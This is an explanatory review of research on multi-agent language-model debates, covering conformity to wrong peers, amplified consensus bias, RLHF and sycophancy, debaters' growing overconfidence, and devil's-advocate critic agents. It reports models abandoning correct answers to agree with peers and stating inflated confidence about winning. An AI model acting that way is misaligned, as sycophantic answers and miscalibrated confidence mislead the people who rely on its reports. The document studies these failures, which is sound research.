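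The wording of the request also affects how often models change their answers. On the same questions, a request to "answer again" changed 8.8% of answers, while a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7%. The differences between models are even larger. On the MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked again without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers (48%) when it could see its peers' answers. Without this control, researchers would have attributed those changes to the peers' answers, which had reduced them.

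### Numbers of peers and quality of argument

To test how much a wrong argument adds to a wrong answer, Hao and colleagues showed models a single peer whose message came in four versions. The models adopted its wrong answer at these rates:

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
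| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary debates. The comparison within each column is more useful. A plausible wrong argument worked best on all three models, while empty text worked better than a plain claim only on GPT-4o. The wrong arguments were also the longest messages, so length may account for part of their effect.

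Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, varied both the arguments and the appearance of agreement. They took 400 humanities questions on which Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer a probability above 80%. The model then read three prepared responses that all argued for the same wrong answer. Some sets contained persuasive arguments and others deliberately weak ones, and some ended with a line stating that all three agreed. The model switched to the wrong answer at these rates:

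| Arguments | Without the closing line | With the closing line |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.25% | 45.5% |
| Persuasive | 35.75% | 81.0% |

Better arguments misled the model more often, by 25 to 36 points. Adding a closing line that declared a consensus had a larger effect, 35 to 45 points, so nonsense with that line misled the model more often than good arguments without it. Yet the line added no information, because the model could already see that all three responses reached the same answer.

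Breaking the consensus had an even larger effect. In a version where the peers had names, the model gave way to three wrong peers 75.75% of the time, but only 5.25% of the time when one of the three argued for the right answer. Stating the right answer without arguing for it achieved 80% to 90% of this reduction. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people also conformed less when the group was not unanimous.

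### A correct minority gives way

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then lowers it by 20%. Four copies of a model answer that the price is back where it started, because the changes cancel. The fifth answers that it is 4% lower, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. All five then read one another's reasoning and answer again.

Hao and colleagues report how often GPT-4o moved in such positions, among copies that had kept their answer when asked again without peers. A copy that was right, with no peer in agreement, moved to a wrong answer 95.9% of the time. A copy that was wrong, with three peers in agreement and one right peer against it, moved to the right answer 14.8% of the time. Treating every other copy as keeping its answer, and the five decisions as independent, gives:

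- expected number of right copies after the exchange: 0.041 + 4 × 0.148 ≈ 0.63, down from 1
- probability that no right copy remains: 0.959 × 0.852⁴ ≈ 51%
- probability of a right majority: about 1.5%

The lone correct copy would do better if the copies shared only their answers, without explanations. Under that condition, right copies gave up their answer 68.4% of the time, and wrong copies switched to the right answer 18.9% of the time. At those rates, an average of 1.07 of the five copies would end up right, and the chance that none would falls to about 30%. A reader who checked the multiplication would side with the fifth copy, but the measured rates come from harder questions, where it may be difficult to see what is wrong with four similar arguments. The 95.9% figure is also based on only 98 cases.

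When two copies are right and three are wrong, the right answer has a much better chance than when only one copy is right. At the corresponding rates, an average of 2.1 copies are right after they exchange reasoning, and there is a 34% chance that the majority is right. An immediate vote would have been wrong every time. Debate can therefore turn some correct minorities into majorities, though a copy that is alone in being right usually switches to a wrong answer.

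### Groups of mixed ability

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put stronger and weaker models in the same debate. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU when they answered alone. The groups answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debated for two rounds and voted. The researchers repeated this five times with different samples. The table gives the accuracy of a vote before and after debate:

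| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
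| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Three of the ten groups were made up of identical models. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The group of two Llamas and one Mistral lost about seven or eight points on every test, although Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. In groups where two GPTs outnumbered a weaker model, the losses were about two points or less, which could be chance.

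More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This comparison partly reflects how many answers were right to begin with, because a group that is mostly right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Hao and colleagues found the opposite, but their copies started with only 37% of the answers right, so they had far more errors to correct. To show that wrong peers are more persuasive than right ones, an experiment has to compare the share of right answers that become wrong with the share of wrong answers that become right.

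Wynn and colleagues also found that models abandoned right answers most often when no other debater agreed with them. Because the models may have switched in order to agree with the others, the researchers told them they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they increased. But a model that judges the majority's answer to be correct would still adopt it, so the result doesn't rule out conformity.

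### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared the two rates directly. Four open models of seven to nine billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then read the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers gave no reasons, only lines such as "I go with (B)". All six gave the right answer in one condition and the same wrong answer in another. In a mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

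| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.6% | 62.9% (all peers wrong) | +47.3 points |
| Wrong answers that became right | 32.7% | 51.5% (all peers right) | +18.8 points |

However, the mixed group is an awkward baseline because it already favours the right answer by three votes to one. A unanimously right group only widens that lead, while a unanimously wrong group reverses it. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly gives 62.9% against 51.5%, a much smaller asymmetry. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that a bare answer doesn't help the model solve them.

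Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost regardless of whether the group was right, abandoning 95.5% of its own right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B seldom changed its answers, but it was much more likely to abandon a right answer (18.4%) than to correct a wrong one (5.0%).

Hao and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o. They compared right copies with wrong copies that had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers shared each copy's answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, wrong copies switched to the right answer at a rate 8.75 percentage points higher than right copies switched to a wrong one. The two studies used different models, questions and sources of peer answers, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that falsehood spreads more easily. A more robust finding is that many wrong copies had no right peer to learn from. This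 was true of 49.2% of the wrong GPT-4o copies that had kept their answer when asked again, and only 11.3% had a majority of right peers.

Wrong peers can also make existing errors more alike. In the experiment with simulated peers, 56.8% of answers that were already wrong changed to the peers' unanimous wrong answer. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they make the error harder to outvote later because several models now share it.

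Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models give up right answers to agree with a group. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 23 open models, models facing a unanimous wrong group changed 22.8% of their right answers to multiple-choice questions, but 71.0% when they had to recall facts without options.

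### Telling models to think for themselves

Hao and colleagues tested whether a prompt encouraging independence would help models that adopt their peers' answers too readily. They built a predictor of which copies would adopt a peer's answer and gave the prompt to the most susceptible fifth. In that fifth, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, changes from wrong to right by 2.1, and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a margin of error from −3.5 to +2.0, so the prompt brought no detectable gain.

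The researchers then used the answer key to give such a prompt only to copies that had started out right. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points among the copies most at risk. Independence therefore helps when someone already knows which copies started out right, but nobody knows that in a real debate. A calculator can help identify some of them, as can running the debaters' code, which AgentVerse does.

General advice to reason carefully has the same limitation. Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect once more after reading their peers. This reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were unanimously wrong, but it also reduced helpful changes from 52.7% to 33.4% when the peers were unanimously right. The models were mostly returning to their first answers. Telling them to think step by step likewise protected right answers from wrong peers and made wrong answers harder to correct.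 The study of 23 models describes the trade-off as nearly one-dimensional, meaning that methods that make a model resist wrong peers also tend to make it ignore right ones.

### How a small bias becomes a consensus

Debaters can also converge on a shared preference where no answer is right. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with equations that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Each debater chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1. The average score, m, is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. In simplified form, the average after the next round is

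next m = tanh((c × m + b) / T)

Here c is the total pull toward conformity, which grows with the number of peers each debater reads, and b is the debaters' initial bias. T is noise, which Okawa controls through the sampling temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks its words. The tanh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off at 1 and −1.

Because of this, each round multiplies a small lean by about c/T. If c/T is below 1, the lean fades unless the debaters' own bias sustains it. If c/T is above 1, the lean grows until nearly everyone agrees. Suppose T = 1 and b = 0.05, so a debater on its own picks the favoured option 52.5% of the time. The group settles at 55% when c = 0.5, but reaches 94% after about ten rounds when c = 1.5.

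In Choi and colleagues' counting model, by contrast, the average belief stays where it started, because the copies give each answer in proportion to its share of the counts. Above the threshold, Okawa's debaters respond more than proportionally to a small majority. Real debates usually have between three and ten members, and in groups that small, chance turns the sharp threshold into a gradual rise.

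Okawa tested this on choices with no right answer, such as picking the symbol O or I, or assigning a task to Jane or John. At low temperatures, small biases grew into near-unanimity within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments. At low temperatures they quickly agreed on portfolios concentrated in American companies, and those portfolios performed worse.

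Conformity may not explain every case. When Okawa fitted the equation to the debates about names, the GPT models had negative conformity, meaning that they tended to move away from the majority, and a negative c can't cross the threshold. Low temperature alone can make copies agree, because each copy then picks the option it favours nearly every time. With b = 0.05 and T = 0.02, a debater that reads no other answers would choose the favoured option 99% of the time.

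Mixing models weakens the consensus because the next m is an average of different responses. If half the debaters have c = 1.5 and half have c = 0.3, a small lean is multiplied by 0.9 in each round at T = 1, so it shrinks, although the first half alone would amplify it. Opposite biases also partly cancel. In groups of three, uniform teams of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek ended at average positions between −0.7 and 0.5 as Okawa varied the bias, while mixed teams stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. A weaker consensus isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Mixed groups lost accuracy in most of Wynn and colleagues' comparisons.

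### Does training on human approval cause it?

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training rewards the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highly rewarded replies of the model before RLHF. The model might then also agree with other models, and *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) considers it plausible that a learned deference to context extends to groups of models.

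RLHF does not seem to be the main cause, because base models, which have learned only to predict text, do not appear to resist their peers any better. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models from four families with their trained versions, using questions both versions could answer. The base models yielded to their peers at least as often as the trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, Qwen's base model yielded 92.0% of the time and the trained version 37.9%. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also found less conformity in models trained to follow instructions.

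A trained model may give way less often simply because it was surer at the start. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, therefore measure how firmly a model holds its answer separately from how far a claim moves it:

gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

A claim can change a model's answer only if it pushes the suggested answer up by at least the gap in natural log probability between the two answers. A model that gives its own answer 90% and the suggestion 5% has a gap of 2.9, while a model that gives its own answer 60% and the suggestion 30% has a gap of 0.7. A push of 1 would therefore change only the second model's answer. The 80% minimum in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment only partly controls for this, because a model at 81% and a model at 99% both pass.

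Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken at different stages of training, and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim swayed it more than a claim from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when someone objected with a message like "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every later version dropped its answer more often than its base model did, even at equal firmness. Versions that had only imitated example replies did this too, so approval training, in which models learn from comparisons between replies, can't be the only cause.

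A debater has already committed to an answer when it reads claims that contradict it. Kumarappan and Mujoo's models read their peers before answering, so their experiment mostly tests deference to claims. Yao and colleagues tested models that had committed to an answer, but the objections came from users and named people. Neither experiment tested a base model and its trained descendants in a debate where each answered first and then read other models' reasoning.

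## How confident debaters are while being contradicted

A model in a peer debate can drop its answer when others disagree. In a formal debate, each side has to keep its position but can still become less sure of winning. In the main experiment on whether this happens, debaters rated their chances higher once an opponent had started to answer them, the opposite of what we would expect if opposition reduced overconfidence.

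### Measuring overconfidence without an answer key

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. One motion would have capped any individual's voting rights in a large social media company at 15%.

1. Both sides wrote opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's.
2. Each side read both openings and wrote a rebuttal, in which it had to quote the claims it was answering.
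3. Each side read both rebuttals and wrote a closing speech.

After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in notes. It had not yet seen the opponent's speech for that round.

Nobody can look up whether a voting cap is a good policy. But the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side wins exactly when the other loses, so the two chances must add up to 100%. If one side rates its chance at 80% and the other at 85%, at least one rating is too high. Over any set of debates, the two sides together win exactly half the time, whoever the winners are. The accuracy term in the formula for overconfidence is therefore known in advance:

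overconfidence = average rating − 50%

The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones, so overconfidence grew from 22.9 points to 33.3.

Prasad and Nguyen also tried to use a jury of six AI judges to decide who had won. The jury was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates, and it favoured the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They were able to set its verdicts aside because the calculation doesn't depend on them.

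### Debating a copy of oneself

A model might rate its chances above 50% because it expects a weaker opponent. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had models debate copies of themselves and told them that the other side was equally competent. They varied this version in several ways:

| Opponent and instructions | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
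| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, and told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| A copy, with both sides' ratings made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| A copy, and told to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| A copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 67.5% | 70.6% |

Confidence ratings rose in every version. When debating different models, nine of the ten models became significantly more confident between the opening and the closing. QwQ-32B rose from 79% to 93%. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 65%.

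In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides rated their chances of winning above 75% at the end. The same happened in 35.0% of the debates between copies of the same model and in 33.3% of those with public ratings. It never happened when the models had been told that their chance was 50%.

That last result may show only that models can repeat a number. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 50% after every opening and closing speech. Average confidence across the ten models still rose by 7.1 points, but about half of the rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started at 36% and 43%, so some of it was a correction of underconfidence.

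Making the ratings public had little effect. It is unclear whether the models in that version were given the 50% figure, because the prompt in the paper's appendix includes it, but according to the results tables it was left out.

Asking models to consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence from 11.1 points to 3.1. An instruction to imagine the opponent's case thus restrained confidence more than reading the actual case did. The models still ended 20 points overconfident.

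People are overconfident in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models', which Prasad and Nguyen take as a sign that people adjust more to the circumstances of a debate.

### What the ratings can prove

As Prasad and Nguyen say, it is logically impossible for both sides to have a high chance of winning, but two well-calibrated debaters can both rate their own chances as high in a particular debate if they have different information. Each has just written a speech that the other hasn't read, and both speeches may be unusually good.

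Calibration still limits how often both debaters can rate their chance of winning above 75%, because more than 75% of such ratings would have to belong to winners. In the debates between different models, both sides gave such a rating at the end of 37 debates and one side did in 19, for 93 ratings in total. Each debate has one winner, so at most 56 of those ratings (60%) can have come from winners. The models were therefore overconfident, even if the side that gave the only high rating won all 19 of those debates.

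A more serious problem is that the ratings were bets. According to the appendix, each debater began with 100 tokens. A winner received the amount of its own bet plus the opponent's, and a loser forfeited its bet. If p is the chance of winning, b the debater's own bet and c the opponent's, and the winner's own bet counts as a gain, then

expected gain = p(b + c) − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b + pc

Whenever a debater's chance of winning is above 50%, a larger bet increases its expected gain. A debater that is 55% sure of winning should therefore bet all 100 tokens, and one model's private notes contain this conclusion. If the rule had penalised the squared distance between the rating and the result, the same debater's best bet would have been 55.

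The private notes suggest that such calculations were rare. Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each bet with the notes behind it. That model judged only 3.1% of bets in debates between different models to be higher than the notes warranted. But about 60% of these notes contained no number, so the comparison often depended on how the model interpreted words such as "likely".

The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading a counterargument from the effect of writing a reply, because models always rated their confidence just after writing a speech of their own. Reading the counterargument might lower confidence, and writing the reply might then raise it by more. A rating taken between the opponent's speech and the reply would show whether this happens.

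A debater's rating of its chance of winning, even if honest, doesn't measure whether it thinks the motion is true. A lawyer can become surer of winning a case that she thinks her client deserves to lose. The models had to argue for a side they had not chosen, and nobody asked them whether the motion was right. We therefore can't infer that a model would also become surer of a false medical or mathematical claim when someone contradicted it. To test that, researchers need questions with known answers.

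### Debaters who may concede

In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) used 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, all with known answers. One concerns an elite institution that admits students for talent and for hard work. Talent and hard work are negatively correlated among admitted students, and the question is whether talent affects how hard these students work. It doesn't, because the correlation arises from admissions, where applicants with less talent had to work harder to get in.

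The debaters were two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One, chosen at random, answered first and stated its confidence. The other looked for flaws in the answer, then agreed or disagreed. If it disagreed, the first model could concede or defend its answer, and the second then gave the final reply. On the question about talent, DeepSeek-R1 took the correlation as proof of an effect but conceded when Qwen3 explained the selection.

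Debate raised accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. In 577 cases, it corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Based on the models' initial accuracy, the first speaker was wrong about 1,900 times in all, so these corrections account for about 30% of the mistakes. The critic was therefore useful in cases where the first speaker's confidence could not have been used to spot the error.

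The debaters' confidence hardly reflected this. Vamosi and Forkert's charts show that confidence increased sharply when the models agreed. When a model changed its mind, it often became surer of its opponent's answer than it had been of its own, and its confidence did not fall when it defended its answer.

The rise after agreement is partly reasonable, since two different models reaching the same answer is some evidence that it is right. The steady confidence of a model that has just met with disagreement is harder to justify. Suppose that two models are right 84% and 78% of the time and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the better one is right is

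(0.84 × 0.22) / (0.84 × 0.22 + 0.16 × 0.78) ≈ 60%

So unless the better model can show what is wrong with the criticism, its confidence should fall to about 60%.

Both models were also more likely to change their answer when their opponent stated higher confidence, although Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether the models were responding to the stated confidence or to better arguments. Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right, because the models were generally about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones.

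The prompt told the first speaker to be confident, which probably raised the ratings. Vamosi and Forkert also had no group in which a model tried again on its own, so some of the 577 corrections might have happened without a critic. All the questions come from one synthetic test published in 2023, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

### Evidence from newer studies

Prasad and Nguyen ran their debates between February and May 2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Nobody appears to have repeated the zero-sum test on the newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from peer debates, where the questions have known answers but the debaters aren't assigned sides.

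In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models with up to 120 billion parameters. In most of the tasks that did not involve programming, the models answered alone, then read one another's answers, explanations and confidence ratings for up to four more rounds. The models became more confident even when their answers were wrong, so Pitre and colleagues advise against using stated confidence alone to decide when to stop a debate or which model to trust.

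In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of one model debated whether statements were supported by a source text. Their confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) and only weakly with being right (0.10). Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those given with 90% or more. But debate made confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53.5% after the first round to 60.6% after the second.

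Bertalanič and Fortuna found that confidence was less informative after debate than after self-correction. In their experiments, between 78.5% and 95.6% of all confidence ratings were exactly 100, depending on the model. A rating that starts at 100 can't rise, so an experiment with such models would understate any tendency of debate to increase confidence.

These increases and the one in the zero-sum contest need different explanations. Copies in a peer debate usually move towards agreement, and the martingale model shows how they can become surer by counting one another's guesses as evidence. But a debater with an assigned side reads only objections from its opponent, so agreement can't be making it more confident.

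### Confidence in the words themselves

A model's stated confidence is just more generated text. Researchers can also look at the probability the model gave each word fragment as it wrote its argument. If these probabilities drop when the reasoning goes wrong, they could show uncertainty that the stated confidence does not reflect.

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confident Liar*, using debates between a Constructor, which builds an answer, and an Auditor, which checks it. The two models scored work against a rubric, while a third judged the quality of each side's reasoning and flagged critical failures.

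The probabilities identified the Constructor's failures fairly well and the Auditor's poorly. When one flawed and one sound piece of reasoning are picked at random, the probabilities rank them correctly 80.4% of the time for the Constructor and 63.4% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing. A debate system that relied on these probabilities would have trouble detecting its critic's mistakes. The probabilities may work less well for the Auditor because a critic can write a fluent, predictable objection whether or not it is sound.

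However, a model decided what counted as a failure, so the figures measure agreement with that model's judgment, which may differ from the truth. They also cover only rubric scoring, though Keramati and colleagues propose extending the study to mathematics and factual questions.

### Contestants and onlookers

The people or models who watch a debate may learn more from it than the debaters do. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges' confidence rose most after a consultancy, where there is no opponent. It went from 57% to 73%, but their accuracy fell. In one of the two kinds of debate tested, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy improved.

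A debater's task gives it little reason to become less confident when contradicted. It reads the opponent's speech looking for points to rebut, and it has already written its rebuttal when it rates its chances of winning. A judge reads both speeches and has no case to defend. Opposing arguments could therefore inform the judge without making either debater less confident. The models in CRAwDAD were between these two roles, since they argued with each other but were free to concede. They corrected many errors, but their confidence still rose.

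This account draws on experiments that used different models, questions and measures of confidence. To test it directly, researchers would have to record the confidence of both debaters and the judge throughout the same debates, on questions with known answers. They could also include debaters trained to state calibrated confidence, as Zhu and colleagues did for peer debate. That training may not carry over to a debater who has to defend an assigned answer.

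## AI systems in the role of devil's advocate or red team

A language model will argue against almost any claim on request, even one it would otherwise support. Researchers have therefore used models as critics in discussions among models, in meetings between people and in checks on finished work.

### The Catfish agent

When models work on a medical case as a team, they often settle on a diagnosis without any real discussion. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, call this silent agreement. They found it on 61% to 89% of difficult questions in MedAgents and MDAgents, two earlier systems that simulate teams of doctors. Their remedy is the Catfish agent, a model whose job is to disrupt the agreement. It is named after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving.

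A moderator model first judges how difficult a case is, and the Catfish agent gets more freedom in harder cases:

- In a basic case, the moderator drafts a diagnosis by itself. The Catfish agent checks the reasoning and comments only if it finds a meaningful flaw.
- In an intermediate case, the moderator recruits specialists and gives the Catfish agent a specialty too. The specialists answer separately and then discuss the case in rounds, while the Catfish agent looks for contradictions, weak justifications and missed diagnoses.
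- In an advanced case, several teams work on the problem one after another. The Catfish agent moves between them and chooses its own specialty, and the team members have to answer its challenges.

How strongly the devil's advocate objects depends on how the others came to agree. If they are converging on little evidence, it gently suggests that they consider alternatives. It asks pointed questions about unsupported conclusions and openly challenges a group that has agreed quickly and uncritically. An intermediate discussion ends when two objections in a row produce no real disagreement or the rounds run out, and the moderator then decides.

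The Catfish agent contributes its own answers as well as criticism. In one example, a team considered replacing a kidney patient's diuretic with one of two newer drugs. The agent, acting as a kidney specialist, objected that the switch would not deal with her high blood pressure and proposed adding amlodipine, which the team then recommended.

Wang and colleagues tested partial versions of the system with GPT-4o on difficult questions from MedQA, a medical exam:

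| Version | Correct answers | Silent agreement in intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Catfish agent advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Catfish agent joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The set has 100 questions, so adjusting the tone produced five more correct answers, which could be due to chance. The gain of fourteen from the whole design is more convincing.

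The system also outscored methods without a critic. Averaged over nine medical tests, it scored 32.8% with GPT-4o. Voting among several step-by-step answers scored 25.3%, and a form of self-correction scored 26.9%. The next best method, AFlow, which searches for a good sequence of prompts, scored 28.9%. MedAgents and MDAgents scored 20.0% and 16.1%.

However, the benchmark's designers chose these questions partly because models do badly on them. In PubMedQA, one of the nine tests, the answers are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would get about 33% right. GPT-4o alone scored 9% on the selected questions, and the Catfish system scored 37%. When a model's first answer is nearly always wrong, almost anything that makes the model change its answer will raise the score. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right, the same objections could lower the score. On the MMLU questions,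 which Wang and colleagues consider simpler, the Catfish system scored 28.8%, less than voting (30.1%) and AFlow (38.4%).

It is also unclear how much harm silent agreement does. On MedQA, the models in MedAgents agreed silently on 64.0% of all questions and on 61.9% of the questions they got wrong, so they were wrong slightly less often when they agreed silently than when they didn't. For MDAgents the figures were 61.0% and 68.1%, so its models were wrong more often when they agreed silently. Quick agreement may only mean that a question looked easy, whether or not it was.

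### Disagreement that leaves the answer unchanged

A critic can improve an answer only if someone changes it. Qian therefore measured how much models disagreed separately from what they concluded, using 50 multiple-choice opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

The committees had two or three members. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others used different GPT-5.6 models, and mixed committees combined Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Each member first answered alone. The members then replied to one another, and with each reply a member rated its agreement with the message it was answering and restated its own choice.

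Each reply came with one of three instructions. A friendly member had to look for common ground and concede good points. A hostile one had to test each position hard and agree only for a substantive reason. A neutral one got no instruction about tone. In committees of two, members reported strong agreement in these shares of replies:

| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Replies in which the choice changed |
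|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Models from one family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Models from three developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Across all committees, including those of three, members strongly agreed in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Hostile copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement. Hostile members of mixed pairs reported qualified disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for hostile copies.

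The ratings reflected the content of the replies. A model from another developer read the replies without seeing the ratings or instructions, and its rating matched the member's in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases. But each member's first and last choices were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of Qian's comparisons.

Members rarely changed their choices, and mostly did so after conceding an objection. When a member strongly agreed with an objection to its own position, it changed its choice every time in committees whose members all came from one developer and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Each type of committee had only 16 to 20 such cases.

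Hostile members were still free to agree, so Qian also tested a true devil's advocate. In 300 cases from the mixed pairs, Qian privately instructed one member to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member then reported qualified disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, compared with 25.7% in the original debates. But that member changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

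The devil's advocate had some effect on how strongly a member supported its earlier reasons. On a seven-point scale, Qwen rated its own earlier statement 5.54 after reading the forced objection and 6.76 after reading neutral filler of about the same length. Inkling's rating hardly changed. Having already stated an answer affected the choice itself far more than the objection did. Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% when the discussion included its own answer.

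These results can't show whether the models should have changed their minds, because the questions have no correct answers. In a debate about university education, both members completely rejected the idea that boys need it more than girls do. One criticized two of the other's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and kept its choice, which seems sensible. On another question, a member that keeps its choice may be ignoring a good argument or rejecting a bad one, and the measurements would be the same in either case.

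Models changed their answers far more often in the experiments by Hao and colleagues than in Qian's. Qian used newer models but also a different kind of question, and many members probably had little to disagree about, since they strongly agreed with most messages without instructions on how to behave. Hao and colleagues followed up only on questions where the copies had already disagreed. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that newer models resist pressure better.

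Qian suggests that members rarely persuade one another because they have the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so an objector seldom has anything new to say. He recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree, but he has not yet tested this.

### Devil's advocates in groups of people

Unlike the members of these committees, people in a group usually know different things and have reasons to avoid objecting. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that human devil's advocates struggle to argue for what they don't believe and that colleagues may come to dislike them. A model can take over the role without that social risk.

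*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. Groups made predictions about risk with advice from an AI system, while a language model playing devil's advocate objected to the system's recommendation in some groups and to the majority's opinion in others. Objections to the recommendation showed promise in helping groups follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Han and Martelaro summarise the result by saying that, under the right conditions, groups examined the information more carefully and made better decisions.

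In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied groups in which one person had less power than the rest. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could influence whether the junior received part of the payment. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one. Each group discussed one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

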